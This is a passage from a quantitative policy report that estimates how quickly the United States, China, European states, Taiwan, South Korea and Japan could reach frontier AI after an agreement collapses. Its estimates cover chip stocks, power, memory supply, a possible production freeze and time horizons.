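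The result for staff also assumes that twice as many people finish the preparation in half the time, but in practice people often duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect, known as "stepping on toes", in its model of AI research. If doubling the staff made preparation only 1.4 times as fast, State B would save 64 days, and chips and power together would become the better investment.

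Comparing the effects of doubling each input is fair only if the inputs are about equally hard to double. A government may be able to double its engineers by reassigning people from other companies, but it can't double its chips if foreign suppliers refuse to sell. The analyst can instead change each input by the largest amount the state could realistically achieve within the period.

Some assumptions barely affect an estimate. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* estimates how much faster researchers work when AI helps them produce eight times as much code. The estimate stays close to 2.83 times as σ changes, because two effects nearly cancel. If coding and other research work are complements, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding more than eightfold to explain the output. But the extra code is also worth less to them. The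 cancellation depends on the eightfold figure and doesn't carry over to State A, whose score varies fivefold with σ.

### Carrying uncertainty through

Each input has a range, and the simplest way to combine them is to calculate the result with every input at its best value and again with every input at its worst. For the 193-day training run on one million H100e, suppose the true number of chips lies between 500,000 and 2 million, utilisation between 15% and 60%, and the training requirement between 1.6 × 10^27 and 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. The run would then take between 15 days and 6.7 years. This range is too wide to be useful, and the inputs are unlikely to be all at their best or all at their worst.

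A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Epoch AI used this method to estimate chip smuggling. If the three ranges above each have a 90% chance of containing the true value and their errors are independent, about 90% of results would fall between 43 days and 2.4 years.

The same calculation shows that the training requirement is the largest source of uncertainty in this case and therefore the figure worth researching further, although it is not an input the state can increase. Knowing it exactly could narrow the range to between 72 and 514 days, a bigger improvement than exact knowledge of either chips or utilisation would bring.

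A simulation can be misleading if it treats σ like any other input. Whitfill and Wu's two versions give values near 0 and 2.6, and neither supports the midpoint of about 1.3. State A scores far behind State B at 0, about the same at 1.3, and ahead at 2.6, so separate results for 0 and 2.6 are more informative than a blend.

A simulation also can't account for mistakes in the model itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) runs Monte Carlo simulations to forecast when AI will automate coding and then AI research. Changes to the model's structure pushed its median date for full coding automation back by about three to five years, and the forecasters say these changes affected their views more than new evidence did. One of them then moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for errors he hadn't found and for possible data shortages. But he also raised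 his estimate of the chance of rapid progress after full coding automation, partly because projects with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute.

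## Choosing the time horizon: the United States and China compared

An input that arrives after a breakout ends cannot help, so the length of the period can change which input holds a state back. Over three months, a state depends on chips it has already installed and powered, plus any rented chips until their owners cut them off. Over a year, it can also finish half-built data centres, bring in generators and install the chips that suppliers deliver in the first nine months. New chip factories, grid connections that take five years to build and engineers who have not yet led a large training run matter only over about three years or more.

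China's shortage of HBM restricts its chip supply more than anything else in 2026, but it has no effect on a three-month breakout. A memory wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, and installing the chip adds more time.

### Three months

Suppose a breakout began on 1 January 2026, when the United States had about 14.4 million H100e and China about 2.0 million. If each state pooled half its chips and ran them at 30% utilisation for 90 days, the United States could perform 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP and China 2.3 × 10^27. Grok 4's training run used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest published estimate for any single model as of 2025. The United States could perform that much computation 34 times and China nearly five times.

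Assuming that China could pool half of its compute is generous. At 17%, the central one-year figure in the earlier US example, it could still perform 7.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by then were running. Reducing China's total by the same fifth would leave it just above Grok 4's training compute.

Both states therefore have enough total compute to reproduce a 2025 model within three months, but poor organisation could stop either from doing so. If China needed 60 days to connect its chips, it would have 30 left, enough for about one and a half runs, so one failure late in a run could use up its margin. China has only about 1.1 million H100e of foreign-made chips, so a project that avoided Huawei's less reliable software would have to collect nearly all of them to reach the one million in the example.

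Experiments also take compute. If they needed three times as much as the final run, a Grok 4-sized project would take 2 × 10^27 FLOP in total, nearly all of China's three-month total. Good data, experienced staff and a strong starting model would reduce that need, and stolen weights could remove it.

These conclusions hold only for a target near Grok 4's size. For a training run ten times larger, China would have less than half the compute it needed, while the United States would have more than three times what it needed. If experiments used another three times as much compute as the run itself, the whole project would need 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and neither state could finish it in three months. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used to train their newest models, so the 2026 frontier may already be near that level.

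### Projecting one and three years

Longer periods require assumptions about supply, lost access and failed chips. January 2026 is a convenient start date because published estimates of chip stocks exist for that date and Epoch AI's projections of chip output run to 2028.

| Assumption | United States | China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting stock (H100e) | 14.4 million | 2.0 million | Estimates for the end of 2025 |
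| New chips in 2026, 2027 and 2028 (H100e) | 22, 45 and 94 million | 1.5, 0.9 and 1.9 million | Extrapolated from published figures |
| New chips that get power | 60% | 100% | Rough, from US sites on schedule in 2026 |
| Delay between delivery and use | 3 months | 3 months | Epoch AI's reference case |
| Starting chips that fail each year | 10% | 10% | Illustrative, as no public rate exists |
| Rented chips (H100e) | None | 1 million, with an 80% chance of keeping them for two weeks | Illustrative |
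| Pooling fraction | 50% | 50% | Illustrative |
| Utilisation | 30% | 30% | Illustrative |

The US figure for 2026 assumes that the world's stock grows 2.5-fold, from 20 to 50 million H100e, and that 72% of the new chips go to the United States. After that, supply grows 2.1-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI's projections imply for Nvidia. A separate estimate for 2026 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, is similar. It put US production at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, or about 23 million H100e, as quoted by the Hudson Institute.

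China's 1.5 million for 2026 consists of 880,000 H100e from Huawei, 100,000 H200s already in the mainland, and as many smuggled chips as in 2025. The figures for 2027 and 2028 assume that smuggling stops and foreign memory runs out. They include the chips that Huawei and its domestic competitors make with Chinese HBM, and as many Huawei chips with slower memory as in 2026. Smuggling may well continue, but Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Nvidia announced technology on 30 November to track where its chips are.

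The table gives chips in millions of H100e. It weights new and rented chips by the share of the period in which the state could use them.

| | US, 3 months | China, 3 months | US, 1 year | China, 1 year | US, 3 years | China, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting stock, less failures | 14.4 | 2.00 | 13.7 | 1.90 | 12.3 | 1.71 |
| Rented chips | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.01 |
| New chips | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 0.42 | 26.4 | 1.68 |
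| Average available | 14.4 | 2.12 | 17.4 | 2.35 | 38.8 | 3.40 |
| Total compute (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 8.2 × 10^28 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 5.5 × 10^29 | 4.8 × 10^28 |
| Working stock at the end | 14.4 | 2.0 | 26 | 3.3 | 107 | 5.8 |

The United States has about seven times China's compute over three months or a year, and 11 times as much over three years. Its working stock at the end of 2028 is about 19 times China's. New chips have little effect in the first year because a chip delivered in 2026 works, on average, for only 28% of that year.

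Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Assuming this figure covers the power of whole sites, it equals about 750,000 H100e if the chips are all H100s, or 1.4 million if they are all B200s. The projection for China already includes about 1.1 million smuggled H100e by the end of 2026, so the claim could raise it, but not by much.

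### From memory to chip performance in China

In a one-year breakout, China would gain more compute from a decision to allow chip imports than from making more chips. Importing the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong and installing them within three months would raise its average compute by 19%, while doubling Huawei's 2026 output would raise it by 11%. IFP estimates Huawei's output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents (roughly 210,000 to 540,000 H100e), much lower than Epoch AI's estimate. Using IFP's figures would lower the estimate of China's one-year average by only 4% to 8%.

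Over three years, the factories matter more, and so does the reason they fall short. On a logarithmic scale, memory supply accounts for about 81% of Nvidia's total advantage over a Huawei restricted to Chinese HBM in 2026, and 52% in 2028. The weaker performance of Huawei's chips accounts for the rest. The two are almost equally important by 2028, and chip performance would become the larger problem if Chinese memory production kept growing after that.

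Performance is also harder to fix. Epoch AI expects the advantage of Nvidia's best chip over Huawei's to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei plans to double performance in each of its next two generations, but SMIC's next process would pack only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, which use more wafers and fail more often. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that puts the yield of SMIC's 7-nanometre process at 26%, against 90% at TSMC. Pairing less memory with each unit of computing power would ease the HBM shortage but could make SMIC's wafers the new bottleneck.

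Better software can get more out of existing chips. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips will expose faults that Huawei can fix. If those fixes raised the chips' utilisation from 15% to 30%, their useful output would double. Better software might also make the very large systems Huawei is building more effective. The company plans to link up to 8,192 chips in one fast network, but it has not published the measurements needed to judge how well they would work together.

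### Power, sites and Taiwan in the United States

For the United States, the simplest way to speed up a one-year breakout is to use more of the chips it already has. Raising the pooling fraction from 50% to 75% would increase its compute by half. Powering every new chip would add only 14%, because most of the year's compute comes from chips that were running at the start.

Power matters more over three years, when removing the 60% limit would raise average compute by 45%. Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of a 49 GW shortfall for US data centres by 2028. That much power would run about 80 million H100e of Nvidia's 2026 chips, more than the United States receives in 2026 and 2027 combined in the projection. Later chips will need less power for the same work, so the shortfall could idle even more compute.

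Total power seems to be a bigger constraint than site size. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A state with fast links can also spread a training run across several sites, but it still needs enough electricity in total.

More Taiwanese output would not help the United States much while it lacked power for the chips, but losing Taiwan's factories would greatly reduce US compute over time. If all new US chips depended on Taiwan, which somewhat simplifies the supply chain, a cut-off at the start would have no effect over three months, but would reduce US compute by 21% over a year and 68% over three years.

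China would suffer from such a cut-off too. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That estimate traces chips through trade between industries, so it covers much more than AI. China increasingly relies on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC for its AI chips, so the US AI project could still lose more new computing power than the Chinese one.

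### If an agreement freezes chip production

An agreement could halt AI chip production as well as limit training. The table repeats the projection with no new chips after January 2026 and all other assumptions unchanged. It assumes the freeze also stops further smuggling.

| | US, 3 months | China, 3 months | US, 1 year | China, 1 year | US, 3 years | China, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
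| Average available (million H100e) | 14.4 | 2.12 | 13.7 | 1.93 | 12.3 | 1.72 |
| Total compute (FLOP) | 1.7 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 6.5 × 10^28 | 9.1 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^29 | 2.4 × 10^28 |
| Working stock at the end (million H100e) | 14.4 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 1.5 |

With the freeze, the United States' advantage stays at about sevenfold instead of growing to 19-fold. In relative terms, this helps China, which gives up about 4 million H100e of new supply by the end of 2028, while the United States gives up nearly 100 million. But the freeze also widens the US lead in breakout time. If both states broke out in January 2029 and trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the run would take the United States four days and China 67 without a freeze. After a three-year freeze, it would take 37 and 265 days, so the United States would finish almost eight months before China instead of about two.

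A freeze on chip production would also give other governments more time to respond. In Gan's example, a mutual pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months, because by then compute has grown enough that a follower who cheats could catch up in 6.9 months instead of 12. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If chip production stopped, catching up would still take 12 months or longer, though chips already on order would keep arriving for some months.

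Scher and colleagues would let chip production continue under monitoring because the chips have other uses. They treat a ban on new AI chips as the alternative if monitoring proves infeasible. They particularly worry that a country could join the agreement, build a chip industry and then withdraw. Their draft agreement therefore includes a presumption that sales of AI chips between members are acceptable, but no such presumption for chipmaking equipment. This matters most for China, because its memory factories could expand greatly by 2030.

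Restarted factories would take a long time to undo a freeze. With a five-month production lag and three months for installation, a restart at 2026 rates would add about 9% to average US compute in the first year and 2% to China's. China's stockpiles of finished dies and memory could add more than its restarted factories would.

### Breakout times for both states

The next table converts the projections into breakout times for a state that starts in January 2027. Matching the frontier takes a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP that repeats a known recipe. Passing it takes another 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP for experiments. Both states spend three months preparing, during which the chips do no useful work. The freeze columns assume that production stopped in January 2026.

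| Target | US | China | US, production frozen | China, production frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the frontier | Already there | 7 months | Already there | 10 months |
| Pass the frontier | 5 months | 17 months | 7 months | 36 months |

These are illustrative central figures, and the training requirement is the main uncertainty. China would need less than five months if passing the frontier took a tenth as much compute, and several years if it took ten times as much. Three months of preparation is probably too short for China, because so much of its stock is domestic chips, on which DeepSeek failed to complete a training run. But the table assumes that training methods stay the same, and improvements would shorten China's 17 months more than America's five because they would have longer to accumulate.

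### The argument over how close China is

People who think China is close start from its models. Hindustan Times describes Chinese developers as having been only about six months behind American ones for some time, and other measurements put the gap at seven or eight months. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can give one laboratory enough chips. It argues that China could already match the clusters of about 100,000 chips that the largest US training runs then used, and might keep pace as those clusters grew towards a million. It also suggests that China could hide large clusters among aluminium smelters and other heavy users of power, so that the United States discovered a major advance one or two years late, by which time a one-year breakout would be over.

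The CSIS paper makes the gap in chips look smaller than it is because it counts each weak H20 as a full chip. It compares 14.3 million US chips with 4.6 million Chinese ones at the end of 2025, a ratio of three to one. Measured in H100 equivalents, the ratio is about seven to one. Known Chinese sites also lag. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about the same capacity as the largest AI data centre had in August 2024, more than two years earlier. CSIS expects the strategy of gathering scarce chips into one cluster to fail once a frontier run needs millions of them.

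Those who think China is far behind also doubt that its models will stay so close to US models. Chinese developers have relied on rented chips and on distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's computing power to remote access, while an analyst at Hutong Research, quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, puts the share at roughly 30%. The US rule of November 2026 threatens much of that supply. Tencent expects delays to its models, and a Maybank strategist told The Straits Times that at least two makers of Nvidia servers had stopped shipping to South-East Asian buyers. Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November, but analysts don't expect him to reverse the restrictions. US developers have also tried to stop distillation, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that China's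 lag could grow to nine months.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an IFP estimate that a 16-fold US advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation recovers roughly half of it. If the lead grows by the same number of months with each doubling of the compute ratio, each doubling is worth a little over three months. The increase in the ratio from 7:1 to 19:1 by the end of 2028 would then add only about four and a half months. This is a second-hand account of one estimate, but it suggests that even a much larger chip gap might lengthen the lag by months rather than years.

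If the goal is to match existing models, that supports the view that China is close. It is weaker evidence about China's ability to pass the frontier, where a state has nobody to copy. In an open breakout, Chinese developers would lose access to US models and could no longer distil new ones, though they would keep what they had already learned.

China's larger power supply is a weaker reason to expect the two countries to be close, at least before 2029. Heffernan believes energy will decide the contest, but he also estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use at most about a tenth of China's data centre capacity by the end of 2026, so chips would still limit China. Its electricity would matter more if the United States ran so short of power that most new American chips sat unused.

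## European states

Europe has far fewer AI chips than the United States or China. Its chips are spread across many countries, and American companies own a large part of them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's share of world AI compute at about 5%. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Encourages Europe's Lagging AI Sector, Encourages Data Center Buildout* (2026) gave the same figure in October. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates a world total of 17.1 million H100e, a little below the 20 million used so far in this report. Europe's 5% share is therefore between 0.9 and 1.0 million H100e.

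### Chips in Europe at the end of 2026

Europe 2031 also lists known AI data centres and projects that they will reach about 2 GW by the end of 2026. That would power about 1.3 million H100e at 1.5 GW per million, the average for all chips sold by the end of 2025, or about 1.8 million with newer chips. The 5% share may already be out of date, because world capacity was about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and is growing about 2.2-fold annually. At that rate, 2 GW would be only 3% of the total by the end of the year.

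No comparable public totals appear to exist for France, Germany or the United Kingdom. Europe 2031 says that most European AI compute is in the Nordic countries, and Epoch AI described the French and German roles as marginal in May 2025. Purely for illustration, the estimates below give each of the three states a tenth of the European total, or 130,000 H100e. About 1 million H100e of that total is in the EU, and the rest is in the UK, Norway and other non-members.

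US companies own about 78% of the world's AI compute, but only 72% of it is in the United States, so at least 6% is American-owned and located abroad. That 6% is about a third of all compute outside the United States and China. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all run large data centres in Europe, so a reasonable guess is that US companies own half the compute there. On that guess, the EU has about 500,000 H100e that no US operator could lock.

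Governments own very little of this compute. The largest public machine is JUPITER in Germany, which has 24,000 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. It belongs to EuroHPC, a supercomputing programme that the EU and its member states fund jointly, so Germany could not take it over without a dispute with its partners. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 of the same chips. EuroHPC's LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy use older chips that together add perhaps 9,000 H100e. The four machines hold about 40,000 H100e, 3% of the European total. JUPITER alone would need more than two years to repeat Grok 4's estimated training run.

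### Announced, funded, built and running

Planned capacity is much larger than existing capacity. In November 2025, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues expected five EU "AI gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 chips, by 2027 (*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*). The table lists such plans separately from working machines.

| Project | Stage | Size | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
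| JUPITER, Germany | Running | 24,000 chips | 24,000 |
| Isambard-AI, UK | Running | 5,448 chips | 5,400 |
| Mistral's training cluster, France | Running | About 4,000 chips | 9,000 |
| Mistral's site near Paris | Funded in March 2026, number running unclear | 13,800 chips | 47,000 |
| Alice Recoque, France | Planned for 2026 | "Exascale" public machine | No comparable figure |
| Five EU gigafactories | Announced, with part of the money committed | 500,000 chips | 1.2 to 1.7 million, if Nvidia Blackwells |
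| Mistral's wider European network | Announced for 2030 | 1 GW | About 0.9 million |

The experience of the French company Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large language models, shows how long each stage takes. According to Mistral's own timeline, its first Blackwell racks arrived in July 2025, were running its software in test form by December, went into production use in February 2026 and took on their first outside customers in March. Getting the chips took longer. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports that computing power bought with Mistral's third large funding round, which closed in September 2025, had still not arrived in early October 2026. A European project that began raising money on the first day of a breakout might therefore wait about 18 months for working chips, unless a government could get them ahead of other buyers.

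The gigafactories are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) still described them as targets of InvestAI, an EU programme that aims to mobilise €200 billion. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* reports criticism that much of that sum is repackaged money spread over many years. At the US average of 24 months from approval to running chips, a site approved at the end of 2026 would open at the end of 2028. The gigafactories would add nothing to a one-year breakout and only about a year of computing to a three-year one. Even if all five open, together they will have fewer chips than the American site Colossus 2 has today, which Woodward and Rogoyski put at about 550,000.

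### What Mistral Large 4 shows

On 6 October 2026 Mistral released a preview of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. Journal du Net says the company trained it on about 4,000 Blackwell chips drawing 10 megawatts, while IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives 3,800. Mistral says it trained the previous model, Large 3, on 3,000 older H200 chips. The newer cluster could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in six months at 30% utilisation, less than a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4.

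Large 4 did well for so little compute. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave the preview a score of 38, the highest for any model from outside the United States and China. At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, from 39 to 46. Large 4 scored 82% on one hacking test and 16% on another.

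So Europe has at least one team that can train a large model from start to finish. Mistral also says it relied much less on distillation than its competitors did. If so, losing access to stronger American models would slow Mistral less than its competitors. But Large 4 doesn't show that the team could run 500,000 chips together. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Journal du Net that the difference in training comes from scale, which depends on computing power, and that the company has mastered the rest of the recipe. The second claim is hard to check until the company has a much larger cluster.

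Few other European organisations train such models. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) counts 104 new large language models from the United States in 2024 and 2025, 62 from China, six from Europe and two from the UK.

### DeepMind and emigration

Britain probably has more people with frontier experience than any other European country, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But they work for an American company and use its chips and internal software. The British government could offer them jobs on a national project and perhaps make it harder for them to leave. It couldn't make them bring Google's code or chips, so those who joined would have to rebuild their tools on different hardware. Some would rather move to California.

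Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about recruitment. They find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and suggest that an attractive international project could "call home" many of them. Only some of the 87 have any tie to Europe, since the figure covers every other country in the world. It also includes people who left their home countries long ago. Citations build up over a career, so a highly cited professor may never have led a large training run.

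Fewer AI researchers may be leaving Europe now. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. If the decline continued, Europe would keep more of its new graduates over three years or more, but it would still lack the experienced people who had already left.

### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues, in a paper published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argue that no mid-sized economy can afford a frontier programme alone, short of a wartime economy, but that a group of them can. Members would pool computing power, researchers and expensive expert-labelled data in a few shared centres, with distributed training linking other sites. The paper's models for this are CERN and Airbus. It projects these hardware and training costs:

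| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These projections assume that past growth rates will continue, and the paper warns that they are unreliable. It also cites Anthropic's chief executive, who expected training runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, several times the paper's own figure for that year.

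Its estimate of existing compute is also low, because it uses totals from Epoch AI's list of known clusters, which misses most of the world's chips. By that count, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100e in October 2025, compared with 231,000 for China and 1,079,000 for the United States. Repeating Grok 4's training run on 79,000 H100e would take about eight months.

The plan assumes, as the paper states in a note, that members can keep buying advanced hardware, much of it from US companies. It also assumes that governments can build an organisation that decides quickly, although the paper acknowledges that slow consensus has hampered earlier multinational projects. A breakout would strain both assumptions, but it is also one of the few situations in which European voters might accept something like wartime spending.

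### Breakout times for Europe

The next table uses the same assumptions as the estimate that China would need seven months to match the frontier from January 2027, including three months of preparation and a pooling fraction of 50%. The first column of times assumes that capacity grows steadily towards Europe 2031's forecast of almost 21 GW in 2031, with 37% in France and 9% in Germany, and that each new gigawatt runs a million H100e. Europe 2031 gives no share for the UK, so the table uses Germany's 9%.

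| | Chips at the start (H100e) | Deliveries continue | Deliveries stop | Deliveries stop and US-owned chips are lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 1 million | 12 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| France | 130,000 | 29 months | 8 years | 16 years |
| Germany | 130,000 | 37 months | 8 years | 16 years |
| UK | 130,000 | 37 months | 8 years | 16 years |

The times for individual states could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the starting chip stocks are guesses. Even so, the EU could match the frontier with chips already on its territory, while a single state would depend almost entirely on new ones. Passing the frontier requires four times as much compute as matching it and would take the EU 26 months with new chip deliveries, or four and a half years without them.

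The United States could stop the deliveries, and it would have a reason to even if it didn't object to the project. Europe 2031 notes that chip suppliers are already working close to full capacity, so extra chips for Europe would have to come out of someone else's allocation. After an agreement collapsed, the United States would want those chips itself. European governments could seize American-owned data centres, but the operators could lock them first, so the control discount would apply to the chips in them too.

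The need for joint decisions would slow the EU further. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so a joint breakout would require governments to agree on funding, sites and control of the finished model. Each month of negotiation would add a month to the total unless technical preparation could start in the meantime. Some members might prefer to stay inside the agreement. If members holding a third of the chips did so, the EU's 16 months would become 22. Negotiations among so many governments would be nearly impossible to hide, so other states could start responding before the first training run began.

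### The price of staying at the frontier

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude, more bluntly than the Oxford blueprint, that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts, and that a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. Five gigafactories of that size would therefore cost $15 billion to $25 billion, roughly what the EU has committed. Catching up with the leaders would cost far more. Keynes, in *Where is Europe’s AI boom?*, mentions a suggested €800 billion over three years and compares it to a parkrunner's dream of becoming an Olympic sprinter. At $40 billion a gigawatt, that sum would pay for about 23 GW, slightly more than the total capacity Europe 2031 expects the continent to have in 2031.

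Woodward and Rogoyski's case depends partly on the frontier continuing to advance. They accept that a determined state can always build last year's model, because better methods keep reducing the compute it takes, but they object that an adversary may have a better one. If an agreement had frozen the frontier, last year's model would be the frontier, and a European state that broke the agreement could reach it without matching American spending year after year. If the agreement collapsed and everyone resumed frontier development, their objection would fully apply.

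One recommendation is that smaller states spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on computers within their borders for running open-weight models. These would do little for a training run, but they would protect a breakout project from losing its AI assistants. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences for any foreigner to use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and European engineers who relied on them lost access within days.

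### ASML and Zeiss

Europe is strongest earlier in the supply chain, where ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that focus their light. Europe 2031 forecasts that about 700 of these machines will be in use by 2031 and treats them as the main limit on the growth of AI compute. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce 390 to 430 GW of compute between 2026 and 2031, only slightly more than the forecast for the whole world.

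Stopping exports of ASML's chipmaking machines would take years to have much effect. If ASML would otherwise ship about 60 machines a year, a halt from January 2027 would leave chipmakers with roughly 13% fewer machines than planned after one year and 43% fewer after five. Withdrawing engineers and spare parts would hurt chipmakers sooner, though nobody outside the industry knows how soon. Neither measure would give Europe any chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading AI processors. ASML also depends on the United States, because it makes the light sources for its machines in California.

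In a breakout, the machines would be most useful for bargaining. In Europe 2031's more ambitious scenario, European governments use their place in the supply chain to obtain more American-made chips. A credible threat to stop servicing the machines could persuade Washington and Taipei to keep delivering chips. According to the table, continued deliveries would save the EU four months and France more than five years. But the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and the German government licenses Zeiss's, so France could not make the threat alone, and Britain would have no role in it.

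### What holds each state back

France, Germany and the UK have too few installed chips to match the frontier within a year. Each would need about 1.4 million H100e at the start, about eleven times what the table lists for it. More engineers or electricity would not help. Chips also limit the EU, but it could reach the frontier sooner by using more of those it already has. Without new deliveries, pooling 75% of them instead of 50% would cut its time from 16 months to under 12, provided that member states agreed quickly and American operators did not lock their machines.

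Over three years, France depends on continued chip deliveries. Power should be less of a problem there than in neighbouring countries, because nuclear plants provide a steady supply and developers have already announced gigawatt-scale sites. Germany also needs chip deliveries most, followed closely by grid connections. Europe 2031 suggests reusing old industrial sites with large connections, which would shorten the wait. Britain has the same two problems, but DeepMind's staff could make good use of the chips if Britain had them. Whether the EU as a whole can pass the frontier within three years depends on chip deliveries.

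## Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

European states would struggle to break out without chips from Taiwan, but Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could not break out quickly either. Companies there make the main parts of most of the world's AI chips, but they make them for foreign customers, mostly American, so few finished chips stay in the region.

### Who makes what

TSMC in Taiwan prints the logic dies and joins them to the memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the HBM, and Japanese companies supply chemicals and machines that advanced chip factories need. These are approximate shares of each stage, with a dash where no figure is available:

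| Stage | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 2% | – | 2% | US 66%, Europe 29% |
| Logic chip design | 8% | 2% | 3% | US 73% |
| Making logic dies for AI chips | 90% | 6% | – | US 3%, China 1% |
| HBM | – | 88% | – | Mostly Micron (US) |
| Advanced packaging | 75% | – | – | – |
| Photoresist (the light-sensitive coating used in printing chips) | – | – | Over 90% | – |
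| Machines that apply and develop photoresist | – | – | 96% | – |

The two design rows come from MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025). The shares for logic dies come from *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, by the data vendor WireScreen. They are consistent with ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, which attributes 92% of capacity for the most complex logic chips to Taiwan. The rest come from an unsigned web page, *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), and are less reliable.

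Four US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025 and take 80% to 85% of TSMC's advanced packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nearly every advanced AI chip passes through a packaging plant in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can use customs records to estimate where the chips end up. On that basis, the United States received 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

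There appears to be no public estimate of the chips installed in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan in 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* called Japan's role marginal in 2025. MUFG counts 2.2 million servers of all kinds in Japan, between Germany's 2.5 million and France's 1.6 million, so the 130,000 H100e assumed for each of those two countries is a reasonable guess for Japan too. The estimates below use the same figure for South Korea and Taiwan, with less evidence, and any of the three could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Like France and Germany, each would need about eight years to match the frontier without new chips.

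### Diverting Nvidia's output

Taiwan's government has a possible shortcut: it could seize chips before they left the island. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, or about 440,000 a week. Two weeks' output would be about 880,000 H100e, the same as Huawei's expected production for the whole year.

The next table applies this to a breakout. It assumes that Taiwan puts every seized chip into one training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the figure used earlier for matching the frontier, at 30% utilisation. The total includes the weeks spent seizing chips and three months to install them and prepare. The power figures cover the whole site and assume Nvidia's B300, which MUFG rates at 1,400 watts and about 3.8 times the TPP of an H100.

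| Weeks of output seized | H100e | Power needed | Training run | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 million | 0.4 GW | 14.3 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 0.88 million | 0.8 GW | 7.2 months | 11 months |
| 4 | 1.8 million | 1.6 GW | 3.6 months | 7.5 months |
| 8 | 3.5 million | 3.2 GW | 1.8 months | 6.6 months |
| 13 | 5.8 million | 5.2 GW | 1.1 months | 7.1 months |

Seizing a month of output would therefore put Taiwan close to China's seven months. Seizing more would save little time, because the extra weeks spent waiting for chips would offset the shorter training run. The United States would lose comparatively little, since two weeks' output is less than 4% of Nvidia's annual output. But Taiwan could not do this in secret, because Nvidia would notice the missing deliveries within days.

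### What stands in the way

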